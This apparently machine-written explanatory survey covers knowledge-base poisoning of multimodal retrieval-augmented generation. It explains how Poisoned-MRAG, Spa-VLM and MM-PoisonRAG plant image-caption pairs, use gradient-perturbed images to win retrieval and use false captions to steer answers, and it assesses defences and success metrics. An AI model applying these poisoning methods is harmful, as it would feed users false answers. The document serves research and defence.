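# Poisoning multimodal retrieval-augmented generation: attacks that must win retrieval and change the answer

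## How multimodal retrieval works and what a poisoned entry must achieve

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a question-answering system searches a store of documents, called the knowledge base, and gives the best matches to a language model along with the user's question. In multimodal RAG, the knowledge base holds images as well as text (captioned photographs, product pictures, scanned pages), and the answer comes from a vision-language model, which takes both kinds of input. Operators use RAG to keep answers current and reduce invented facts.

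With retrieval, the answer depends on what is in the knowledge base, and many knowledge bases take in material from Wikipedia, the open web or user uploads. In knowledge-base poisoning, the attacker exploits this by planting an entry that makes the system answer a chosen question, or every question, wrongly, without altering the models. The search has to pick the entry out of perhaps hundreds of thousands, and the entry then has to change what the model writes. An entry can meet one of these requirements and still fail the other.

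### From question to answer

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-PoisonRAG*, give the example of a user who asks which colours a furniture brand offers its chairs in. Before any question arrives, the system has run every picture in the knowledge base through an image encoder, a neural network that converts it into an embedding: a list of several hundred numbers, best thought of as a direction in space. A text encoder does the same to the question. The usual retriever here is CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar directions. The retriever scores each picture $I$ against the question $q$ by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

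$$s(q, I) = \cos\big(f_T(q),\, f_I(I)\big),$$

where $f_T$ and $f_I$ are the text and image encoders, and keeps the highest-scoring entries.

Many systems pass these top-k entries directly to the generator. Ha and colleagues add a reranker, a vision-language model that assesses whether each of the top five candidate images is relevant to the question. The system sorts the candidates by the probability the model assigns to "Yes" and keeps one or two, depending on the benchmark. The generator, another vision-language model, then receives the remaining images with their captions and writes the answer.

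The retriever encodes each entry as a vector without using the question, while the generator processes the full entry together with the question. A change to an entry may therefore have a large effect on one and almost none on the other.

### What the search compares

An attacker's options depend mostly on which parts of an entry affect its similarity score. In the pipeline above, the search compares the question only with pictures, so a caption doesn't affect the first ranking, although the reranker and the generator may both read it. The attacker therefore needs a picture that ranks high in the search and can put the false claim in the caption.

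Other systems accept a photograph together with the question ("which building is this?") and search for image-text pairs. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, attack a system of this sort. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, write out the simplest way of fusing the two halves, which is to add their embeddings. For a query with image $I_q$ and question $u_q$, and an entry with image $I$ and text $t$,

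$$\mathbf{q} = f_I(I_q) + f_T(u_q), \qquad \mathbf{d} = f_I(I) + f_T(t).$$

Expanding $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ gives a sum of four similarities: image with image, text with text, query image with entry text, and query text with entry image. This helps an attacker who controls the whole entry and can guess the query, because they can maximise the image-image term simply by copying the query's photograph. An attacker who controls only half the entry has a harder task. In FAIRP's setting, the knowledge base generates the caption, so the attacker's image must make up for any amount by which the caption lowers the sum.

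Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, consider text-only questions and a weighted score,

$$s = \alpha\,\langle e_q, e_{\text{img}}\rangle + (1-\alpha)\,\langle e_q, e_{\text{meta}}\rangle,$$

where the $e$'s are the embeddings of the question, the image and its metadata (caption, tags, alt-text). Someone who can edit only metadata moves only the second term, and at $\alpha = 1$ has no grip on retrieval at all.

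Some systems match the question against image captions instead of the images themselves. A captioning model writes each caption when the image enters the knowledge base. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this design alongside direct text-to-image search. In its version, the caption is used only for retrieval, and the generator sees only the image. An attacker who uploads an image can influence the caption only through what the image shows. The image therefore has to produce an ordinary, relevant caption and still mislead the generator.

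Visual document systems store images of whole pages, such as reports or slides. The question and answer are text, but each entry is only an image. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Pic is All it Takes* that this makes poisoning considerably harder, because the attacker has no text field in which to paste the expected question. Page retrievers may also score entries differently. ColPali, one of the retrievers they test, keeps many vectors per page, finds the best match on the page for each token of the question, and adds up the scores of those matches.

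### The two conditions

Write $D$ for the knowledge base, $p$ for the planted entry, $q$ for a target question and $a^*$ for the outcome the attacker wants. The retrieval condition is

$$p \in \text{Top}_k\big(q,\; D \cup \{p\}\big),$$

which holds when fewer than $k$ entries score above $p$. The generation condition is

$$G(q, C) = a^* \quad \text{with } p \in C,$$

where $G$ is the generator and $C$ the set of entries in its context. A targeted attack needs both to hold for the chosen questions. A universal attack needs them to hold for every question, often with a single $p$.

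Liu and colleagues define both conditions slightly differently. Their retrieval condition requires the planted entry to beat every genuine one, which is stricter than a top-k search requires. Their generation condition requires the model to give the target answer when the planted entry is the *only* thing in the context. This is easy to test, but a real context usually contains genuine entries too, and their presence can make a large difference. Ju and colleagues plant images that displace useful evidence, and count an attack as successful when the system wrongly answers a question it used to get right. In one configuration, the system retrieved three entries per question, which always included at least one planted image. The success rate was 22.8% with one planted image per question, which left two places in the context open to genuine evidence, and 95.2% with three.

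The conditions come from text-only RAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived them in *PoisonedRAG* and noted that they can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. They therefore split the planted document into two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $\oplus$ means joining the texts end to end. $S$ gets the document retrieved. $I$ is a short false passage that a language model writes and revises until it yields the target answer. An attacker without access to the retriever sets $S$ equal to the question, while one with access optimises the wording of $S$ to raise the similarity score.

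With five such texts per question in a store of 2.7 million, the version without retriever access produced the target answer for 97% of questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Both parts of the text contributed. The question alone was retrieved perfectly (an F1 score of 1.0) but succeeded only 3% of the time, while the false passage alone scored 0.48 on retrieval and succeeded 69% of the time. The conflict between winning retrieval and changing the answer depends on the questions, however. On another benchmark, HotpotQA, the false passage alone scored 0.99 on retrieval and succeeded 100% of the time, presumably because a passage about the right subject already resembles the question.

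The attack succeeded less often in later tests. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured a 62% success rate for the same version on Natural Questions, which fell to 11% after they added a moderate number of extra texts with the correct answer. The retrieval score only halved, from 0.96 to 0.48, so the correct texts evidently weakened the attack both by taking places in the context and by contradicting the planted texts that were still retrieved.

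An image-text pair comes already divided, and Poisoned-MRAG carries the split over almost directly.

### Moving an image towards a question

Where the score depends on the picture, an attacker with white-box access to the retriever (its parameters and gradients) can optimise the picture directly. The similarity score is a smooth function of the pixel values, so calculus gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises it. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps in that direction and after each step pulls the image back if it has strayed too far from the original. The method comes from work on fooling image classifiers, notably *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The update rule, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives it, is

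$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} J\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size (unrelated to the weight above). $J$ is the quantity to increase, which is the error for a classifier and the similarity to the target question for a retriever. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its starting value. Ha and colleagues leave out the sign and step along the gradient itself.

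The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most that each pixel value can change. Shereen and colleagues use 8/255, so a value that starts at 120 on the 0 to 255 scale must end between 112 and 128. If a step would take it to 131, the projection sets it back to 128. Liu and colleagues allow 32/255 in one of their attacks, about an eighth of the full range. Every value can change, and a 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for CLIP, has about 150,000 of them, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the embedding.

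The same procedure works on a generator if $J$ is the probability of the attacker's answer, and One Pic runs it on a weighted sum of the retrieval and answer goals. It doesn't work on text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Edemacu and Shokri instead have a language model write many candidate captions and keep the best-scoring one.

### The modality gap

CLIP has a peculiarity that makes the push easier. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that its image embeddings and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space. They measured this modality gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, over 5,000 captioned photographs. It came to 0.82, on a sphere of radius 1. They also report average similarities of 0.47 between pairs of images and 0.51 between pairs of texts. If the same CLIP encoders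 lie behind all three figures, as seems likely, the average similarity $m$ between an arbitrary text and an arbitrary image follows from

$$0.82^2 \approx 0.47 + 0.51 - 2m,$$

which gives $m \approx 0.15$. Two texts on unrelated subjects thus tend to score far higher than a text and an unrelated picture. Even a matching picture typically gets only about 0.3 from CLIP. An image whose embedding has crossed into the text region could therefore outrank the honest pictures for almost any question, and Ha and colleagues build their universal attack on this.

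Researchers still dispute why the gap exists. Liang, Zhang and their co-authors argue that random starting weights put the two encoders' outputs in different narrow cones, and that the contrastive training loss, which rewards matching pairs for scoring higher than mismatched ones, leaves the cones apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including too little training and captions that carry different information from their images. It also notes that narrowing the gap after training can make a model worse at its ordinary tasks. Penalties applied during training look more promising. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes one that shrank the gap and improved image classification.

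Shereen and colleagues found a distinct gap in CLIP and very little in two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME. On one of their datasets, a universal image ranked first for every test question under CLIP and for none under the other two. This fits the explanation, but they compared only three retrievers, which also differ in size and training. A further experiment suggested that ColPali's scoring rule accounts for part of its resistance. The gap should also matter less where captions stand in for images, since the retriever then compares text with text, and in fused search, where the query and the entry each contain both kinds of embedding.

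### Measuring success

Three rates describe an attack. Retrieval success is the share of target questions for which the search selects the planted entry. Steering success is the share that give the attacker's outcome once the entry is in the context. End-to-end success is the share that give it when the whole system runs. If $R$ stands for "the planted entry reaches the generator" and $A$ for "the attacker gets the outcome", then

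$$P(R \text{ and } A) = P(R) \times P(A \mid R).$$

Suppose an attacker has 100 target questions. The search retrieves the planted entry for 90 of them, and the generator gives the attacker's intended answer on 45 of those 90. The attack's overall success rate is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the system uses a reranker, the rate is also multiplied by the chance that a retrieved entry survives reranking.

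The rule is exact only if steering success is measured on the questions where retrieval worked. Researchers often measure it by forcing the planted entry into the context for every question, including those where retrieval would fail. If steering then succeeds on 50 of 100 questions, and the search retrieves the entry for 90 of them, end-to-end success could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.50, depending on how many questions are in both groups. It can also fall outside that range if other entries in the real context affect the answer.

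In Vis-Poison, multiplying the retrieval and steering success rates gives a close estimate of end-to-end success. The best retrieval success for caption search over 30,000 COCO photographs was 79.8%, and steering success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as generator was 69.5%. Their product is 55.5%, close to the highest reported end-to-end figure of 55.87%. In One Pic, with GME as retriever and a single retrieved page, the universal image had a steering success of 100% but a retrieval success of zero, so the attack as a whole failed.

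Published metric names don't reflect this distinction. ASR-G, the generation version of attack success rate (ASR), is an end-to-end figure in Poisoned-MRAG but a steering figure in Vis-Poison. The 98% average for Poisoned-MRAG's stronger variant on InfoSeek is therefore not comparable with Vis-Poison's 69.8%. Definitions of plain "ASR" also differ in which questions they include and what counts as a success.

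| Work | Label | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ASR-G | End-to-end success; a model judges whether the answer matches the target |
| Liang and colleagues, *Vis-Poison* | ASR-G | Steering success, with the planted image as the only context |
| Liang and colleagues, *Vis-Poison* | ASR | End-to-end success |
| Shereen and colleagues | ASR-G-Hard | Word-for-word target reply; steering success where "@-1" marks a forced context |
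| Edemacu and Shokri | ASR | End-to-end success; the final answer appears in the planted caption |
| Ju and colleagues | ASR | End-to-end success; any wrong answer counts, but only on questions that clean retrieval had turned from wrong to right |

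## An image for retrieval and a text for the answer (Poisoned-MRAG)

Poisoned-MRAG plants image-text pairs in which the image gets the pair retrieved and the text supplies the false answer. The text also helps with retrieval because it contains a copy of the user's question. Liu and colleagues published the attack in March 2025, and a later version of the paper is titled *MRAG-Corrupter*. In the system they attack, the query is a photograph with a question, and the generator receives the three image-text pairs that match it best.

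### Why two conditions replace one objective

The attacker's goal is easy to write down. There are $M$ target questions $q_i$, each with a false answer $a_i^*$, and the attacker wants the set $P$ of planted pairs that maximises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big[G\big(q_i,\ \text{Top}_k(q_i,\, D \cup P)\big) = a_i^*\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the generator gives the false answer and 0 if it doesn't. This is simply end-to-end success.

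Gradient methods can't maximise the attack's objective directly. The search either includes an entry or leaves it out, and the answer either matches the target or doesn't, so a small change to a pixel almost always affects neither and the gradient is zero. Half of each image-text pair is text, which can't be changed by small amounts. The generator may also be a commercial model with secret parameters, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the eight in the experiments.

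Liu and colleagues therefore pursue the retrieval and generation conditions separately, in the forms given earlier. An attacker can use a smooth similarity score to work on the first and can try texts on any available model to work on the second. Neither condition covers a context that mixes planted and genuine entries, and the attack is much weaker in that case.

Using the text to change the answer makes sense for a similar reason. A sentence can state the false answer outright, and a RAG generator is meant to take its facts from retrieved material. To get the same effect from an image, the attacker would have to put the falsehood into the visible picture or optimise the pixels against the generator. The second option needs gradients from that model or a sufficiently similar one, and it would have to share a limited perturbation budget with the changes needed for retrieval.

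### The planted pair

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bridge and asks who designed it, and the attacker wants the system to name the wrong engineer. The attacker needs a short description that supports the wrong name. As in PoisonedRAG, a language model writes the description and revises it until it leads a surrogate model, which stands in for the unknown generator, to give the false answer.

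The question $u_q$ again goes in front of the description $r$:

$$T = u_q \oplus r.$$

The copied question's effect on retrieval depends on how the retriever fuses image and text. Under the simple sum of embeddings described earlier, the score has four terms. With the CLIP averages given there, an entry unrelated to the query would score roughly 0.47 for image with image, 0.51 for text with text, and 0.15 for each of the two cross-comparisons, or 1.28 in all. Using the query's own photograph raises the first term to 1 and the total to 1.81. A text identical to the question would bring the total to 2.30. The false description weakens the text match and lowers this total somewhat, but the text still contributes a good deal to retrieval, and an attack that optimises only the image loses that contribution.

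### Dirty-label and clean-label images

The two versions of Poisoned-MRAG differ in the image they use. Their names come from research on poisoned training data, where a "dirty" label is a wrong one.

In the dirty-label version, the attacker plants the query photograph itself, paired with a false statement about it. The attacker needs no access to the retriever, since any encoder gives identical pictures identical embeddings, but must have the exact photograph the user will submit. That is plausible for a well-known picture copied from the web, and much less so for one a tourist takes on the spot. A reviewer or an automatic check could also catch the mismatch between picture and text.

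The clean-label version removes the mismatch. An image generator produces a picture $I_g$ that fits the false description, so the pair looks consistent. But this picture is no longer a copy of the query photograph, and the attacker has to make up the lost similarity with a perturbation $\delta$. Projected gradient descent looks for the perturbation that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = 1 - \cos\big(f(I_g + \delta,\ T),\ f(I_q,\ u_q)\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

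where $f$ is the retriever's joint embedding of an image and a text. The loss is zero when the planted pair and the query point in the same direction. The text stays fixed throughout, so the wording that steers the generator doesn't change while the image moves. This version needs white-box access to the retriever, and it still needs the query, because the query's embedding is the target.

In *DSPrompt*, a separate group, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), rebuilt the clean-label attack to test a defence and measured how much the perturbation raises similarity to the query. With a budget of 16/255, half of what the original paper allows, and 300 steps, the average similarity between planted pair and query rose from 0.78 to 0.97. In an example they show, the genuine candidates score about 0.80. If that is typical, the planted pairs were already about level with the genuine entries before the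 perturbation, which then put them well ahead.

### Results

Liu and colleagues took 50 target questions each from InfoSeek, a benchmark of factual questions about the thing in a photograph, and OVEN, a benchmark of questions about which entity a photograph shows. The knowledge base held 481,782 image-text pairs for InfoSeek and 335,135 for OVEN. The attacker planted five pairs per question. The 250 pairs planted for InfoSeek amounted to only about 0.05% of its knowledge base.

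On InfoSeek, averaged over eight generators, the dirty-label attack scored 1.00 on retrieval and 0.98 end to end, while the clean-label attack scored 0.97 and 0.90. The gap may be wider end to end because of the image that accompanies the false text. In the dirty-label attack, the generator receives the text with the same photograph the user submitted, so the text clearly applies to the question, whereas in the clean-label attack the text comes with a picture of something else.

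Liu and colleagues used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet when comparing Poisoned-MRAG with other attacks. The clean-label attack reached 0.94, while perturbing the image alone scored 0.19 on retrieval and 0.18 end to end. An optimised image is therefore not enough in this system, as expected when the retriever also compares the texts.

In the DSPrompt group's reconstruction, a planted pair ranked first for every InfoSeek question, but the attack succeeded on only 60% of them. Their set-up differs from the original in ways that matter for steering the answer. They gave the generator the retrieved captions without the images, cut each caption to 300 characters, which could remove part of a false description, and used smaller open models. The 60% therefore doesn't contradict the original paper's 90%, but it does show that an attack can win retrieval every time and still often fail to change the answer.

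### Five planted pairs for three places

The high steering rates in the original experiments are due in large part to the number of planted pairs. There are five, and the context has room for only three pairs. If planted pairs take all three places, the context contains no genuine evidence to counter the false answer.

One of the defence tests indicates that this is what happened. Liu and colleagues ran a filter that removes duplicates, which left one planted pair per question. The retrieval figure fell to 0.33, while end-to-end success was 0.54 on InfoSeek and 0.78 on OVEN. The retrieval figure is apparently the share of places in the context that planted pairs occupy. One place in three is 0.33, which would mean that the remaining pair was retrieved for practically every question. If 0.33 were instead the share of questions for which the search retrieved the planted pair, the attack would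 have succeeded on many questions where the generator never received it.

Read the same way, the dirty-label attack's retrieval score of 1.00 in the main results means that planted pairs filled every retrieval slot for every question, and the clean-label attack's 0.97 means that they filled nearly all of them. The 0.98 and 0.90 therefore show how often the attacks steered the answer when almost no genuine entries were retrieved.

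With one planted pair and two genuine ones, success on InfoSeek was 0.54. With five planted pairs, it was at least 0.90 for either version of the attack. The standard error on the lower rate is about seven percentage points with 50 questions, so the drop is far too large to be chance. Ju and colleagues found that success depended even more strongly on the number of planted images.

Still, a single pair that succeeds on more than half the questions is a serious attack, and it does better than its one-third share of the context would suggest. Its text probably helps, because it repeats the user's question and answers it directly. A genuine entry about the bridge may cover the bridge's length and history but not its designer, which leaves the attacker little to contradict.

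### Spa-VLM: a search that compares only photographs

*Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the attack between image and text, but targets a different kind of search. The retriever compares the user's photograph with the photographs in the knowledge base and ignores text. It selects five Wikipedia articles, which may contain dozens of text sections in total. A reranker scores each section against both the photograph and the question, and a language model answers from the top-scoring section without receiving the retrieved image.

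The image therefore only has to win the first search, while the text has to win the reranking and change the answer. Neither is useful without the other. PoisonedRAG's text-only method succeeded on 1% to 2% of questions, and the attackers never succeeded when they planted the poisoned images and texts in separate entries.

Spa-VLM also drops the assumption that the attacker has the user's exact photograph. The attacker collects other photographs of the same kind of thing, runs them through the image encoder and clusters the embeddings. The centre of each cluster is a guess at where the user's photograph will be embedded. Each planted image starts as a picture from a different category, and the attacker uses 40 steps of projected gradient descent to move its embedding towards one of the centres, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

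Yu and colleagues describe the finished pairs as hard for a person to detect. The noise may well be hard to see, but a person might notice that the picture shows one kind of thing and the text describes another. The clean-label version of Poisoned-MRAG was designed to avoid this mismatch.

For the text, a vision-language model writes about 50 words in support of the false answer. The attacker adjusts the text so that its embedding moves towards the reranker's joint embedding of photograph and question, with a penalty for straying too far from the first draft:

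$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\cos(\mathbf{e}_Q, \mathbf{e}_T) + \lambda\,\big\|\mathbf{e}_T - \mathbf{e}_T^{(0)}\big\|^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_Q$, $\mathbf{e}_T$ and $\mathbf{e}_T^{(0)}$ are the embeddings of the query, the text and the draft, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The vision-language model then rewrites the text, up to ten times, until it produces the false answer. Most texts needed fewer than three calls to the model, including the one for the first draft. The attacker needs white-box access to both the retriever and the reranker.

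With five planted entries per question, the attack succeeded on 87% of questions from Encyclopedic-VQA, whose knowledge base has two million articles, and on 83% of questions from InfoSeek, using a version of its knowledge base with 100,000 articles. Without the reranker, it succeeded on 83% for both datasets. Reranking, which Yu and colleagues present as a potential safeguard, gave no protection here against text written with the reranker in mind.

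Five planted entries for five retrieved articles is again a ratio that favors the attacker, but Yu and colleagues also tested larger retrievals. As the number of retrieved articles rose from 5 to 50, success fell from 83% and levelled off at 65%, so the planted text often outranked the text of dozens of genuine articles. This is a good test of ranking but a weaker test of steering, because the language model reads only one section and never has to choose between a planted claim and a genuine one.

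### Defences

A defence can break the retrieval condition or the generation condition, and Liu and colleagues tested both kinds. Paraphrasing targets retrieval by rewording the question before the search, so that the copy in the planted text no longer matches exactly. But the reworded question keeps its meaning, and so most of its similarity to the planted text, and the photograph doesn't change. In Spa-VLM, paraphrasing the question changed the attack's success rate from 87% to 83% on one benchmark and from 83% to 85% on the other.

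Purification also targets retrieval, by trying to remove the perturbation from an image before the encoder processes it. It can weaken only the clean-label attack, because a dirty-label image has no perturbation. Yu and colleagues tried a related defence against Spa-VLM, randomly resizing and padding images, but the attack's success rose slightly. They attribute this to the cluster centres, which target a whole class of photographs instead of a single one.

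Duplicate removal mainly makes the generation condition harder to meet. The one surviving pair is still retrieved, but alongside two genuine entries. Of the defences here with published figures from the original paper, this one shows the effect of genuine evidence most clearly. An attacker can easily get around it by varying the planted pairs. Yu and colleagues found that a filter for duplicate texts removed nothing that mattered, because their language model had worded each text differently.

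Liu and colleagues also tested "structure-driven mitigation", which changes the pipeline itself. They concluded that all four defences had limited effect and came with trade-offs.

Checking whether an entry's image and text agree seems a natural response to the dirty-label attack, but the clean-label attack should pass such a check. A test in DSPrompt supports this. Liu, Lai and colleagues adapted RoCLIP, a method that matches each image with the caption most consistent with it, to rerank the retrieved entries. Reranking lowered the share of questions with a planted pair in first place from 100% to 83%, but a planted pair stayed in the top three for every question, and the attack's success rate fell only from 60% to 58%.

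Their own defence changes the retriever by inserting a few trainable vectors into each layer of the image and text encoders, leaving the original weights unchanged. During training, a simulated attacker keeps producing new planted pairs against the current retriever. The vectors are trained to lower these pairs in the ranking, while a penalty keeps genuine embeddings near their old positions. The training never used the clean-label attack.

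With this defence, a planted pair reached the top three for 18% of questions and the attack succeeded on 12%. If all the successes came from those 18%, a retrieved pair still worked about two times in three, much as it did without the defence. The defence therefore helped almost entirely by making planted pairs less likely to be retrieved. However, the clean-label images in the test followed the original protocol and were not optimised against the defended retriever. An attacker with white-box access to that retriever could repeat the optimisation on it, and the reported results don't show how much of the protection would remain.

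Another approach is to let some planted entries be retrieved but limit the influence of each one. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) measured this for text-only RAG. The language model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, without seeing the others, and the system takes a majority vote. The attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. The vote requires a separate model call for every passage, and it can protect the answer only if genuine passages outnumber the planted ones and broadly agree. If three of five planted pairs filled all three places in the context, the vote would be unanimous for the false answer.

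IRAG, which Luo, Feng and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, applies a related idea to multimodal systems. According to Liu, Lai and colleagues, it combines image-text matching with "hazard separation" across several retrieved references, and it needs multiple redundant references for each query. This requirement could be hard to meet for questions about obscure subjects, where the knowledge base may hold only one genuine entry and an attacker can easily add five.

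## Adding the reranker as a third target (MM-PoisonRAG)

In Spa-VLM, the planted text had to get past a reranker as well as a language model. MM-PoisonRAG must also get past a reranker, but the system it attacks searches by comparing a typed question with pictures alone, so the reranker may be the first component to process a caption. Ha and colleagues published the final version at the ACL conference in July 2026. It presents a local attack, which makes the system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, and a global attack, which uses the same planted material to try to ruin the answers to all questions.

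With a reranker, a poisoned entry has to pass two retrieval steps. CLIP must include it among its five candidates, and the reranker must then keep it. An attacker can try to raise the chance of passing either step, or the chance that a kept entry changes the answer, but doing so with gradient methods requires access to the model responsible for that step.

### Four attack settings

Ha and colleagues define four settings, which differ in the attacker's aim, access and number of entries. "BB" stands for black-box, and "Rt", "Rr" and "Gen" stand for the retriever, reranker and generator.

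| Setting | Aim | White-box access | Planted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA-BB | A chosen false answer | None | One per target question |
| LPA-Rt | A chosen false answer | Retriever | One per target question |
| GPA-Rt | Useless answers to every question | Retriever | Five in total |
| GPA-RtRrGen | Useless answers to every question | Retriever, reranker and generator | One in total |

The local settings are stricter for the attacker than the main Poisoned-MRAG experiments, where the attacker planted five pairs and the context had three places. Here the attacker plants only one pair, which can fill the context only if the context has a single place.

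### The local attack

For example, a user might ask which colours a furniture brand offers its chairs in. The attacker picks a plausible wrong colour and has a language model write a caption that names it. An image generator then draws chairs in that colour, and the attacker plants the image and caption as a pair.

LPA-BB stops there and relies on the picture's subject for retrieval, since CLIP should give a picture of chairs a fairly high score for a question about chairs. But the genuine picture also shows chairs, and the attacker has done nothing to make the poisoned one score higher.

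LPA-Rt starts from the same pair and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the picture. Projected gradient descent looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f_I(I + \delta),\, f_T(q)\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The clean-label version of Poisoned-MRAG solves a similar problem, but it targets the joint embedding of a photograph and a question, while this attack targets the embedding of the question alone. The attacker needs to know how the user will word the question but doesn't need a picture from the user.

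### What the perturbation did to steering

Ha and colleagues tested the attacks on image questions from two benchmarks, MultimodalQA and WebQA. On MultimodalQA the generator receives one entry, so without a reranker the planted pair has to rank first. The plain pair ranked first for 36.0% of questions and produced the attacker's answer for 22.4%. Optimising the picture raised these figures to 88.8% and 56.8%.

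Dividing answers by retrievals gives a rough steering rate:

$$\frac{22.4}{36.0} \approx 62\%, \qquad \frac{56.8}{88.8} \approx 64\%.$$

The perturbation more than doubled how often the poisoned pair was retrieved, and once retrieved, the pair changed the answer about as often as before. Almost all of the gain in end-to-end success therefore came from better retrieval.

However, the two rates come from few questions. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 125, which would make the ratios 28 out of 45 and 71 out of 111. The standard errors would then be about seven and five percentage points, so a loss of ten points remains possible. The optimised pair was also retrieved for many questions where the plain pair had failed. If it kept the original 45 retrievals and 28 successes, it added 66 retrievals and 43 successes, a rate of 65%, so the additional questions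 were apparently no harder to steer than the original ones.

One explanation is that the false claim is in the caption, which the optimisation leaves unchanged. A little noise in the image should therefore not affect a generator that takes its answer from the text. Poisoned-MRAG divides the roles of image and text in the same way.

However, when Ha and colleagues put false captions on true images, the system gave the attacker's answer to only 4.8% of questions. Retrieval may explain part of the shortfall, since a copy of a genuine picture can only match the original's retrieval score. But many of the questions are about visible details, such as colour, and a generator shown a blue chair may well ignore a caption describing it as red.

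The pipeline may also reduce the caption's influence. MM-PoisonRAG follows the design of RagVL, which *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced to improve multimodal retrieval. RagVL gives captions to the reranker, but its generator template includes only images and the question. Ha and colleagues describe a generator that receives image-text pairs. If their implementation kept RagVL's template in some tests, a false caption could have affected the answer in those tests only by influencing which entry the reranker kept.

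The steady ratio makes sense whether the falsehood comes from the caption, from what the picture plainly shows, or from both, because the optimisation disturbs neither. A small perturbation changes a picture's embedding a great deal but barely changes its visible content, so the chairs in the planted picture stay red. This explanation would not hold if the attacker also needed the pixel changes to control the generator.

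### How a reranker changes the odds

The reranker reorders CLIP's five candidates without using their CLIP scores. The attacker's entry therefore only has to place fifth in the CLIP search rather than first, but scoring higher there gives it no advantage in the reranking.

Which effect matters more depends on how often the entry was retrieved without the reranker. If CLIP put the plain pair in the top five for 80% of MultimodalQA questions, and the reranker then preferred it to the other four candidates 60% of the time, the pair would reach the generator for 48% of questions, up from 36.0% without the reranker. If the optimised pair always made the top five and had the same 60% chance with the reranker, it would reach the generator for 60% of questions, down from 88.8%.

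The 80% and 60% figures are invented, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on them. The optimised pair can gain at most 11.2 points from a wider search, and any reranker that ranks it first less than 88.8% of the time will lower its retrieval success. The plain pair can gain much more, because it fails to rank first on 64% of questions and may have come second or third on many of those.

The caption makes the reranker more likely to promote the planted pair. According to Chen and colleagues, the genuine captions in both benchmarks are mostly names of objects or places. A caption written to support an answer to the question can easily look more relevant than a bare name. Their tests also show that a reranker can rely heavily on captions. They trained one version of the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5-13B to judge relevance from images and captions, and another from images alone. On WebQA, the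 first version put 79.7% of the needed images in its top two and the second only 54.5%, slightly worse than CLIP's 57.1%.

A perturbation that pulls the picture towards the question in CLIP's space might also help the picture pass the reranker, because LLaVA and similar models often use a CLIP image encoder. The local objective doesn't reward this, though, and the attacker can't count on it.

How well a reranker keeps out planted pairs depends heavily on how well the operator has trained it. Without tuning, every vision-language model that Chen and colleagues tried ranked the images worse than CLIP on both benchmarks. Untuned LLaVA put the right image first for 72.6% of MultimodalQA questions, against 84.8% for CLIP, and tuning raised LLaVA's figure to 98.3%. An untuned reranker may therefore let a planted pair in by ranking the genuine image too low. Reranking with LLaVA and 20 candidates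 also raised the time per question from about 1.2 to 6.2 seconds, which gives some operators a reason to do without it.

Evidence from text-only RAG suggests that a well-tuned reranker can defend against poisoning even if it was not trained on attacks. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tuned small rerankers on ordinary documents and tested them against existing attacks on Natural Questions. With a MiniLM-based reranker, attack success fell from 72.6% to 34.8% for the version of PoisonedRAG that copies the question, and from 44.2% to 15.8% for the version that optimises the wording against the retriever. For one version of CorruptRAG, an attack that uses a single document per question, success fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. Success fell least for plain false passages, labelled "disinformation" in the paper, from 37.0% to 27.6%.

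The pattern resembles the contrast between the two local attacks. A document that simply looks relevant keeps most of its success when another model takes over the ranking, but one that ranked highly because of a trick aimed at the retriever loses that advantage. Part of the drop occurs because the system counters copied questions by adding the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so the planted text no longer stands out for containing it.

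None of the text attacks did better with a reranker, though, whereas the plain image-text pair can. This is probably because a text retriever has already compared the question with the planted document's full text. In MM-PoisonRAG, the caption has no effect until reranking.

Yang and colleagues also attack the reranker directly. Their method alters about 1% of a false passage, character by character, to raise the reranker's score, and it needs the reranker's parameters. The most demanding version of MM-PoisonRAG's global attack similarly targets the reranker by altering pixels.

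### Two places in the context on WebQA

The local attack is weaker on WebQA, where the generator receives two entries and the attacker has planted only one, so at least half of the context is always genuine. On MultimodalQA, the generator receives one entry, so a planted entry that is retrieved leaves no competing evidence in the context. WebQA's second slot makes the planted entry easier to retrieve but less likely to determine the answer once retrieved.

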